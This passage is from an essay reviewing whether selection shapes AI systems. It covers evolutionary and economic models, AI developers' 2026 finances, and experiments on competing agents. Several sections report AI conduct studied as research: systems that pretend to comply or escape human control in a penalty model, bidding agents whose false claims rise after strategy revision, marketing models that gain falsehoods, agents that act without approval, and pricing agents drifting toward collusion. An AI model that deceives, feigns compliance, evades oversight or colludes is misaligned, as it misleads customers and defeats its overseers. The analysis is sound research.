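The model also assumes that each copy survives or disappears according to its own action. Some training procedures work this way, keeping the attempts that earned a reward and discarding the rest. But a developer who withdraws an AI system after a scandal removes the well-behaved copies along with the others, so a mixture of behaviours would not protect the system.

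Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of making the choice. An agent that always completes the task does best in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion, but it doesn't survive long where rules matter. In their main example, which has 144 kinds of situation, it survives for an average of 1.6 generations.

An agent with fixed weights compares the value of the task with the importance of the rule. If it gives the task any weight, a valuable enough task will make it break even a rule that people always want it to keep. In the example, an agent with the best-fitting weights breaks one such rule more than half the time once the task's value exceeds 3.4. The task values it has met range from 0.25 to 3.

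The third agent counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in each situation, and acts in those proportions. It converges on what people reward, including following rules they never want broken. This is good only if they reward the right things. The agent also keeps learning in later training, which can undo what it learned from people. Suppose it has faced a situation 1,000 times, and people rewarded it for following the rule every time. It then enters a sandbox that rewards only completing the task.

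- It takes 1,000 sandbox trials before the agent breaks the rule at least half the time.
- If evaluators check one decision per trial, they will probably see a first violation within 37 trials.
- If they check 100 copies per trial, they will probably see one within 4.

An agent with a hundred times as much experience with people takes a hundred times as long to first reverse its usual behaviour, but less than ten times as long to commit its first violation. An agent that gives recent experience more weight loses most of this protection. If each trial moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment has just rewarded, seven sandbox trials are enough to reverse it, however long the agent spent with people. Developers could instead build in an absolute ban that no later training could undo, but then the agent could not learn that the ban was a mistake.

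### How fast inherited learning works

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao ask how quickly a population recovers after the environment changes which behaviour is best. A few systems already have the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one. The population's average distance from the best behaviour is the second group's share of the population multiplied by that group's distance from the best behaviour. Selection reduces the second group's share, while learning reduces its distance by improving its behaviour and passing the improvement to its successors.

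If learning closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining distance in each generation, it works faster in the long run than selection alone when

$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the initial difference in log growth between the two groups. In their main example, the best share for one of two actions changes from 40 to 60 per cent. That makes $\Delta$ about 0.081, so learning needs to close at least 7.8 per cent of the distance per generation. Lo and Zhao suppose that it closes 10 per cent, and that one system in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour. To eliminate 99 per cent of the lost growth, selection alone takes about 145 generations and inherited learning takes 22. If the systems also try out a random improvement in each generation before learning, it takes 6.2.

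These figures assume that learning moves towards the right behaviour. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the systems reach that target just as quickly, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the error if some systems kept the right behaviour and real results, rather than the evaluator's scores, determine which systems multiply. But this may be very slow. If the evaluator's target is 55 per cent when the right answer is 60, the correct systems have an advantage of only about 0.005 in log growth per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

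A developer's redesign can easily outweigh selection, for better or worse. An observer who knows what customers reward but not what the developer's evaluators reward could predict the wrong trait for a very long time.

### When helping people pays

Selection might also favour systems that give up some of their own resources to help people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this possibility. Each copy of an AI system either spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people or uses them all to multiply. Occasionally a failure hits all the copies at once, and people restore some of them. People may also reward copies between failures.

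Being useful to people in general isn't enough. If a system makes people richer and they spend the money on all AI systems alike, it bears a cost that its rivals avoid. People must direct their help towards the systems that helped them. Let $s$ be the probability that they help a helpful copy and $1-s$ the probability that they help a selfish one, and let $r = 2s - 1$ be the difference between the two. If the reward in normal times is a fraction $B$ of a copy's normal output of new copies, selection makes every copy helpful when

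$$rB \ge c.$$

This resembles the rule for helping relatives, except that the accuracy of people's choices replaces relatedness. If helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources and people choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent of the copy's resources to make up for the loss.

Some helpfulness can survive even without rewards in normal times, because it works as insurance against shared failures. The share of helpful copies that selection favours is then

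$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r},$$

or zero if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Here $p$ is the chance of a shared failure per generation, and $h_A/h_H$ compares the systems' ability to restore themselves with people's ability to restore them. If $p$ is 2 per cent and $c$ is 10 per cent, perfect accuracy and complete dependence on people give a share of 20 per cent. With 95 per cent accuracy the share is about 15 per cent. If the systems can also restore themselves a tenth as well as people can, it falls below 4 per cent.

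AI systems could become less dependent on people by making their own backups. Once effort put into backups protects a system more than the same effort put into helping people, selection favours systems that make backups and don't help people at all. People might also stop choosing AI systems carefully, because those who check the systems do the work while everyone benefits.

Lo and Zhao call the helpful copies "aligned", meaning only that they perform a costly service. Many useful products do not slow their developers' growth, because customers pay for the service. In the model, this is the case where $rB \ge c$. The insurance mechanism matters for services that nobody pays for, and it depends on failures that hit a whole family of systems at once.

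People can also penalise systems they judge to be selfish, by giving them less computing power or restricting their use. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, genuine compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to comply reduces it by 15 per cent and escaping people's control reduces it by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge honest systems, both selfish and compliant, 10 per cent of the time. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or any penalties.

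| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Pretends | Escapes | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Selfish |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretends |

Compliance wins for penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent. A larger penalty does harm because it also falls on compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, while systems that pretend or escape avoid it entirely. If evaluators made no mistakes, there would be no upper limit. But if pretending cost less than complying, no penalty would make compliance win. Lo and Zhao chose these costs for illustration, so the exact range should not be applied to real systems. The important comparison for real systems is between the cost of complying and the cost of pretending to comply.

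If people stop imposing penalties, selection can undo what the penalties achieved. Suppose that helping reduces a system's fitness by 5 per cent and people no longer distinguish between helpful and selfish systems. The ratio of helpful to selfish systems then falls by about 92 per cent in 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation. The change is much slower when some helpfulness is still an advantage. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, populations that began almost entirely helpful typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to the level of helpfulness that selection favoured. At two AI generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years.

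## Is selection strong and steady enough to shape AI systems?

A change that takes 300 years is little help in predicting the AI systems of the next decade. Economists who have measured selection among ordinary firms often find it weak, which suggests that selection among AI systems could be slow too. Prices, customers and technology in AI also change so quickly that selection may not favor the same traits from one year to the next.

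### How strongly markets select among ordinary firms

Productivity is the obvious trait for a market to reward. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested whether markets do reward it, using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the US from 2000 to 2007. They divided each industry's productivity growth into two parts:

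$$\Delta\Pi = \underbrace{\sum_i \bar s_i\,\Delta\pi_i}_{\text{within firms}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \Delta s_i\,\bar\pi_i}_{\text{between firms}}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the value that firm $i$ adds per worker, $s_i$ is its share of the industry's workers, $\Delta$ is the change over a year, and a bar marks the average of the two years. The between-firms part is positive when productive firms gain share from the rest. It closely matches the selection term in the Price equation, and the within-firms part corresponds to transmission. In the median industry, nearly all productivity growth came from firms improving. The between-firms part made up 10 per cent of growth in France, 9 per cent in the US, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany.

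Dosi and colleagues then looked at sales, since firms compete mainly for customers. In a typical industry, a firm that became 10 per cent more productive sold about 2 per cent more that year. A firm that was always 10 per cent more productive than its rivals grew hardly any faster. Together, productivity levels and changes explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in firms' growth, almost all of it due to the changes.

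This is a problem for selection arguments because they rely on compounding. In Nelson and Winter's model, a firm with a lasting advantage grows faster every year. In these data, a firm had one burst of growth when it improved and then grew at about the same rate as everyone else, so wide productivity gaps remained. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as one a standard deviation below it.

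Other studies have similar findings. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Secchi (2010) found that more efficient Italian and French firms earned persistently higher profits, but that neither efficiency nor profit was closely related to growth. In *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found that Canadian firms' investment in fixed assets rises with productivity and then falls, so the most productive firms don't expand fastest.

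The link between firms' productivity and their growth may also be getting weaker. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate at which jobs shift between firms had fallen by an average of 21 per cent across 19 European countries since about 2000. In many of those countries, firms whose productivity improved also hired fewer extra workers than such firms used to. German data suggest that this is because more productive firms increasingly raised their profit margins and because they used production methods that needed less labour.

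### What the weak results leave out

Alchian's argument was about firms that run out of money, and Dosi and colleagues couldn't study those because their data did not distinguish firms that had closed from firms that had stopped reporting. They also left out firms with fewer than 20 workers. Earlier work they cite shows that about half of new firms close within five years, so much of the selection may happen before firms are large enough to enter their sample. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics* that calculations like those of Dosi and colleagues give biased answers when researchers apply them to a sample of firms, and that correcting the bias meaningfully changes the results for India.

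Productivity may also be the wrong trait to measure. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar. They had data on quantities as well as prices, which most studies lack. Suppose one plant makes 100 tonnes per worker and sells them at $10 a tonne, and another makes 120 tonnes per worker and sells them at $8. The second is more efficient, but a study that measures productivity in dollars would rank it lower, because it brings in $960 per worker and the first brings in $1,000. Foster and colleagues found that efficient plants tended to charge less, and that differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in efficiency. The market was selecting for profitability, which depends on both.

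For AI, this means an engineer's idea of a better system is a poor guide to which systems spread. A model that makes fewer mistakes can lose to one that customers like more or already use.

Dosi and colleagues also found that lasting differences between firms, which they could not identify, explained more of the variation in growth than productivity did. Management may be one of these differences. Bloom, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Management and Firm Dynamism*, found that better-managed firms open better-managed plants and improve the plants they buy, which gives good management a form of heredity. In their model of the US economy, stronger competition shifts activity away from badly managed plants, and a ban on mergers and acquisitions would reduce GDP by about 15 per cent. That estimate depends heavily on the model, because nobody has tried such a ban.

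Competition may also contribute to the large part of improvement that happens within firms. When a firm copies a successful rival's method, the gain counts as improvement within the firm, even though the method spread because it succeeded. Imitation can therefore change a whole industry while every firm's market share stays the same. To predict what will spread, an observer would still need to know what the imitators think caused the success, because they will copy that.

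### Luck among a few developers

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh a real advantage. The *Moran process*, a standard model from population genetics, shows by how much. At each step, one competitor gains a copy and a randomly chosen competitor disappears to make room for it. Competitors with a certain trait are $r$ times as likely as the others to be the one that gains a copy. If $i$ of the $N$ competitors have the trait at the start, the probability that it eventually takes over is

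$$\frac{1 - r^{-i}}{1 - r^{-N}}.$$

If one of five competitors has a trait that gives it a 5 per cent advantage, the trait has a 22 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 20 per cent if it gave no advantage. If the advantage is twofold, the chance is 52 per cent. With 1,000 competitors and a 5 per cent advantage, a trait that starts in 200 of them is almost certain to take over.

Having few developers also makes it hard to tell which trait led to success. When one of five developers expands, all its traits become more common at once, including its prices, safety rules and chatbot's tone. Some of these are *correlated traits*, which spread only because they accompany a trait that customers reward.

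The model exaggerates the role of luck in one respect, because a developer's market share reflects the choices of many customers, whose individual whims average out. Shocks that hit the whole company, such as a failed training run or a lawsuit, do not. *The Granular Drag on Growth* (Llavador Peralt, 2025) models industries in which a few large firms face such random shocks. In that paper's model, and in Swedish data on efficient industries, greater concentration reduces expected productivity growth because less activity moves between firms.

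Luck matters much less in competition among agents than among developers. Companies run agents with many thousands of different combinations of instructions, tools and permissions, and a 5 per cent advantage makes a big difference in a population of that size. A selection argument about how often agents ask for approval is therefore stronger than one about which developer's safety policy will prevail.

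### Investors who pay for losses

Alchian's condition for survival was positive profit, and OpenAI does not meet it. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). On that measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Investors cover the difference. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), they were putting in new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had already provided $11 billion, about as much as the company lost that quarter.

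Anthropic is closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its stock-market listing in November then raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

So investors currently select which loss-making developers continue, based on what they expect those developers to earn later. If investors share a mistaken belief about which traits will be profitable, they can keep the wrong developer going for years, as mistaken investors did in some of Blume and Easley's examples. Investors also have less control than the amount they invest suggests. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders holds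 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Unhappy investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but they can't easily replace the people in charge.

Investors' money lets AI developers operate without profit for a while, but not indefinitely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not customers want it. The company told investors that it had to expand its revenue rapidly to meet these commitments. A developer in that position has a strong reason to favour whatever brings in revenue soon.

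OpenAI may already have responded to this kind of pressure. It began showing advertisements in its chatbot in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called them a "last resort" (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). In August the company put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the $50 billion annual rate it reported for all its revenue in the autumn. In Alchian's terms this was adaptation, because the same company changed its behaviour and no rival replaced it. The timing fits pressure from losses but doesn't prove that they were the reason.

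Customers can act much faster than investors. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Most companies that deploy agents also have ordinary budgets, with no investors to cover a loss. Hendrycks's story about companies that stop checking their agents' work is about deployers, so subsidies to developers do little to weaken it.

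### Does rapid copying make up for weak selection?

A small advantage can have a large effect over enough generations. Suppose that systems with some trait leave 5 per cent more successors per generation than systems without it. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it then grows by 5 per cent each generation, and the trait takes 94 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. The number of years this takes depends on what people are copying.

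| What people copy | Assumed length of a generation | Time to reach half, 5% advantage | Time to reach half, 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 10 years | 940 years | 113 years |
| Major model release | 6 months | 47 years | 6 years |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 month | 8 years | 11 months |
| Agent template | 1 week | 22 months | 11 weeks |

The best answer to the evidence from manufacturing is that AI systems change faster. A manufacturing firm may keep the same machines for decades, while developers replace their models within months and anyone can copy an agent template in minutes. Selection that would be negligible among firms could therefore transform the agent templates in use within two years.

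The table assumes that the advantage per generation stays the same however short the generation is, but often it won't. Copying a template takes minutes, while a company may need half a year to find out that the template is losing it money. The speed of selection depends on how quickly selectors learn which variants are doing well. If the trait has an advantage of 5 per cent a year, weekly copying gives it only about 0.1 per cent per copy, and the time to reach half goes back up to 94 years.

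Buyers can see an agent's price and speed on the first day, while a rare and expensive failure may take years to show up. Rapid copying therefore strengthens selection for traits with quick, visible benefits but does little to strengthen selection against traits with slow or rare harms. For example, an agent that acts without asking saves time immediately, but many of the harms it causes are rare or slow to appear.

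Fast imitation also strengthens selection among features while weakening it among developers. If every developer copies a successful feature within weeks, the feature becomes universal, but its inventor gains hardly any market share. Someone who looked only at market shares would conclude that selection was weak.

### When the ranking keeps changing

The contest between the two largest independent AI developers was very uneven from quarter to quarter in 2026. The growth rates below are from Dina's figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

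| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue multiplied by | OpenAI's revenue multiplied by | Anthropic's growth relative to OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.44 | 1.18 | 2.07 |
| Third | 1.47 | 1.49 | 0.98 |

The companies count sales through partners differently, which distorts comparisons of their revenue more than comparisons of their growth. Any trait that set Anthropic apart doubled its odds against the corresponding trait at OpenAI in the second quarter but gained nothing in the third. If the spring's growth had continued, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.6 times OpenAI's, but it was 1.7 times. OpenAI recovered by releasing new models, cutting prices sharply and putting more effort into agents.

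Let $s_t$ be the difference in log growth during quarter $t$ between systems with a trait and systems without it. Over $T$ quarters, the log of the trait's odds changes by the sum of these differences. If they average $m$ and fluctuate independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum averages $mT$ and has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. An observer can be about 98 per cent sure that a trait with a positive average will have gained ground only once

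$$T > \left(\frac{2\sigma}{m}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a trait is worth 2 per cent per quarter on average. If its value fluctuates by 2 percentage points, an observer needs four quarters to detect the advantage. If it fluctuates by 10 points, the observer needs 100 quarters, or 25 years.

Faster copying doesn't shorten this wait. If systems reproduce ten times as often within each quarter, both $m$ and $\sigma$ become ten times as large and $T$ stays the same. The population follows each quarter's conditions more closely. High speed can therefore make up for weak selection, but not for selection that keeps changing direction.

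Several kinds of change could reverse which trait pays:

- **Prices.** The agent that spent $200 on computing power to earn $230 made less profit than the one that spent $100 to earn $150. If computing power becomes more than 20 per cent cheaper, it makes more.
- **Capabilities.** Better models make errors rarer, which favours dropping human checks. But companies also give better models more important work, where each error costs more, and that can make the checks worth keeping again.
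- **Demand.** OpenAI's president said in November 2026 that businesses now provide most of its revenue. A flattering manner may keep an individual user coming back and be worth nothing to a company that pays for finished work.
- **Rules.** A new law can make a profitable trait illegal.

### Traits whose value depends on their popularity

A trait's value can change as the trait spreads, even if nothing outside the population changes. A game that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 shows how. In a version adapted to AI agents, pairs of agents compete for a block of computing time worth $10. Some agents grab and others yield. Two yielders share the block and get $5 each. When a grabber meets a yielder, the grabber gets all $10 and the yielder gets nothing. Two grabbers obstruct each other and lose $10 each on average.

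If a share $x$ of the agents are grabbers, a grabber earns $10 - 20x$ dollars on average and a yielder earns $5 - 5x$. Grabbing stops spreading once a third of the agents grab, where both kinds earn $3.33, less than the $5 each would earn if all of them yielded. A researcher who measured selection when only a tenth of the agents grabbed would find grabbers earning $8 and yielders earning $4.50, and would wrongly expect grabbing to take over.

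Other traits become more valuable as they spread. In Critch's story about automated companies, each company gains from automating because it can then deal faster with those that already have. Such a trait may lose companies money until enough of them have adopted it, and then become nearly impossible to avoid. Whether it spreads that far depends on its early history, which may be mostly luck.

AI developers and their systems also change the conditions they face, which was Penrose's objection to Alchian. OpenAI's price cuts changed the market for Anthropic. Kahn describes Anthropic offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a guaranteed minimum payment. Customers who accept can't switch as easily when a better model appears. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems take over improving AI. If that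 is right, today's systems will help determine both the next variants and the standard those variants have to meet.

### Do some traits pay in nearly every environment?

A defender of selection arguments can accept all this and reply that selection favors a few traits under any conditions. A system that stops running wins no customers, whatever the prices or laws, and more money or computing power is nearly always useful. In the formula above, such traits would have a small $\sigma$ compared with $m$, and an observer could predict their spread without knowing next year's market conditions.

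Productivity is a good test of this reply because it should help a firm in almost any market. Yet productive firms in Dosi and colleagues' data grew hardly any faster than unproductive ones, and threefold productivity gaps remained within industries. If a trait always helps, we know that selection favors it, but not that it will become common soon, or at all.

The claim about staying in operation also depends on what is supposed to last. Suppose one product keeps 95 per cent of its users each quarter and adds new users equal to 10 per cent of its starting number, while another keeps 80 per cent and adds 40 per cent. The first grows by 5 per cent and the second by 20 per cent, although the second loses users four times as fast. Developers also stay in business by replacing their own models. A model that was hard to retire would last longer but might hold its developer back, and customers could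 then move to a rival with newer models. The rapid turnover that makes selection among AI systems fast is therefore evidence that lineages can do well without individual models lasting long.

There is strong evidence that gaining resources helps developers. OpenAI could not have continued at its present scale without raising outside money. But resources usually have drawbacks. The computing power that Anthropic has reserved will be an advantage if demand keeps growing and a heavy burden if it doesn't.

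It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, in most environments, selection should favour gaining resources when this burdens the system and its selector little and the selector doesn't object. An agent that saves useful notes from every task meets these conditions. They exclude an agent that runs up its owner's bills, because the owner is part of the agent's environment and can get rid of it.

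### How to measure selection on a trait

To measure selection on how often agents act without asking, a researcher would start with a group of agents in use at a given date, including those that companies later drop. Looking only at the survivors would hide the failures, as in Borel's coin-tossing example. The researcher would then compare how often each agent acted without asking at the start with how much its use later grew or shrank.

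Comparing how often customers keep agents with and without a trait can't separate the trait's effect from the effects of others that accompany it. Suppose a company has 100 fast agents, 80 of which act without asking, and 100 slow agents, 20 of which do. Customers keep 90 per cent of the fast agents and 80 per cent of the slow ones, and don't care whether an agent asks. They would still keep about 88 per cent of the agents that act without asking and 82 per cent of those that ask, because more of the first group are fast.

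| | Agents at the start | Agents kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 100 (80 fast, 20 slow) | 88 | 88% |
| Ask first | 100 (20 fast, 80 slow) | 82 | 82% |

Acting without asking does become more common, but only because it accompanies speed. If a developer releases a fast agent that asks first, the apparent advantage will disappear. Biologists deal with this problem by estimating the effect of several traits at once, a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold set out in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983). For two traits, the equation is

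$$\frac{w_i}{\bar w} = 1 + \beta_1(z_{i1} - \bar z_1) + \beta_2(z_{i2} - \bar z_2) + e_i,$$

where $w_i$ is agent $i$'s fitness, $z_{i1}$ and $z_{i2}$ are its levels of the two traits, and $e_i$ is everything the traits don't explain. Each $\beta$ measures the strength of selection on one trait while the other stays fixed. In the example, the $\beta$ for acting without asking is zero.

The method works only for traits that the researcher has thought to measure. An experiment avoids this limitation. A developer could randomly choose which customers get an agent that asks for approval, keep everything else the same, and compare renewal rates. It would need about 6,000 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between renewal rates of 80 and 82 per cent. A large developer has that many customers, but there are too few developers to run such an experiment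 on developers themselves.

One experiment would measure selection in one market at one time. Repeating it every quarter would give estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$, and repeating it where the trait is rare and where it is common would show whether the trait's value depends on how common it is. Researchers would also have to give each agent and its successor the same tests to measure how much of the trait is passed on, since redesign can cancel out the effect of selection.

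## What traits emerge when AI agents compete in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can decide which agents to drop and how to build the replacements, choices that customers and developers make in a real market. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for money. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

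### A market that made agents inaccurate

Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer it submitted, right or wrong. The problems involved multiplying five-digit numbers. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and gave an altered copy of that survivor's prompt to a new agent. They ran each market ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

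| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents became accurate when errors cost them money. When tokens cost them money, they became terse and got nine out of ten answers wrong, although nothing in their market rewarded inaccuracy.

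Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was still 0.78 among agents that faced no market, so it comes from the model and not from selection. Accuracy was a correlated trait, and it fell because the prompts that saved tokens did so by suppressing the written steps. Late prompts in the token market included the line "Do not write a single word", while late prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

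An observer who knew only the payment rule could have predicted terse agents, but predicting inaccurate ones also required knowing how terseness and accuracy are linked in the model. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this link because researchers already knew about it. Many other links between a model's traits are probably unknown, and an observer can't discover them by studying the market.

The agents could not have been strategising, because they had no information about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy, no feedback, no memory of earlier rounds and no contact with one another. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. The survivors succeeded by chance, like the travellers in Alchian's example who happened to be on the right road.

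Selection made the average agent profitable in the first market but not in the token market. An agent needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even in the first market, so a typical agent at the start lost 215 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent there made a profit of 70 units a round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens. Selection had greatly reduced token use, as predicted, but the average agent still used 160 tokens at the end and was losing 60 units a round.

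### Separating selection from rewriting

Rewriting a prompt can change an agent's behaviour even without selection among prompts. To measure this effect, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition (the last row of the table above), in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen prompts. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.117$), with only ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate and so more accurate.

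In terms of the Price equation, the neutral condition isolates transmission, and the difference between a market and the neutral condition reflects selection. By this measure, selection raised final accuracy by 27 percentage points in the market where errors cost money and lowered it by 57 points in the market where tokens cost money. Selection also reduced token use in the token market. Token use rose in the error market, but not significantly more than in the neutral condition, so the rise might have come from rewriting alone.

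The neutral condition probably overstates how much rewriting contributed in the market that fined errors, because it replaced two agents a round, while that market averaged 0.74 bankruptcies a round, or about 19 in a whole run. The market's population of 20 therefore went from 37 to 94 per cent accuracy with less than one full turnover.

Selection was harsher in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Any other quirk of that founder's prompt could have spread along with its terseness.

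The researchers used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot. The market was also unusual because it paid full price for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that inaccurate agents would do worse where customers check the work. Their result is most relevant to work that customers can't or don't check, where a low price is easier to see than a mistake.

### Training models to win an audience

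Selection can also happen during training, where it acts on a model's outputs instead of on whole agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' writing for false claims.

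The table gives the results for the variant with comments. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the audience liked the trained model's writing no better than the untrained model's.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false claims before training | Texts with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
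| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the news story it was summarising had reported at least 78.

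Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and they aren't closely correlated with success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly more often, while Llama's posts won more often and contained fewer falsehoods. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The trade-off is less neat than this suggests, because the two figures come from different training methods.

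El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones, without an equivalent of Pilgrim's neutral condition. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen pitches might also have made false claims more common. The gain in persuasiveness does seem real. When El and Zou showed people 925 pairs of sales pitches, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56 per cent of the time.

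The simulated customers never received the watch case, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review. Training rewarded only the pitch, whereas a seller who depends on repeat business also has to satisfy customers after the sale.

### Agents that revise their own strategies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied what Alchian called adaptation. Two agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private description of what it could do, and the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bids. An auditor, also GPT-4o, saw everything and counted the false claims. The agents then reflected on what had happened and revised their strategies once.

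The researchers ran 50 scenarios with six models. The table shows the average results across the models in the version that gave the agents no instructions about deception.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns that contained a false claim | 48% | 63% |

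Before revision, the agents already made false claims in nearly nine sessions out of ten, so revision didn't introduce deception. Revision increased wins about sixfold, but the number of false claims rose by only a tenth, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than telling more lies. The revised agents may have chosen their lies better or argued better.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a biology term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once a whole population uses it. Their experiment could not test this because it had neither a population nor many generations.

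In other versions, the researchers steered the revision towards honesty or deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after being steered towards honesty, but its "honest" strategy is doubtful evidence that honesty can compete. The auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and another model steered the same way, compared with about 3.7 from agents whose revision was not steered. The false claims did make up a smaller share of the two models' turns.

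The best evidence that deception gives an advantage comes from a test by Ying and colleagues, who took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Gemini and the Qwen model won in all nine with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won in two-thirds of them with an honest one. A lie about one's abilities works in any line of business because, unlike a truthful bid, it doesn't have to fit the job. This is a plausible reason to expect deception to spread among agents that do many kinds of work, although nine scenarios are too few to settle the question.

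### Two sellers with the same adviser

An agent's strategy can also change because another system rewrites it. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two agents running on GPT-5.2 set the prices of competing products. Each could see the other's prices but not its costs or profits. After the agents had traded for 30 periods in each of four markets, a language model studied the records and rewrote the guidance both agents followed. It did this three times.

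The agents' prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what a monopolist would have earned from its product ($p = 0.03$), but their total profit didn't change significantly. For example, if a monopolist would earn 10 from each product, two sellers who earn 9 each are much closer to that than two who earn 14 and 4, though both pairs make 18 in total. The same guidance, which included advice to hold a stable discount relative to the rival's price and to follow the rival's prices upwards, also worked in four markets that the agents hadn't seen before.

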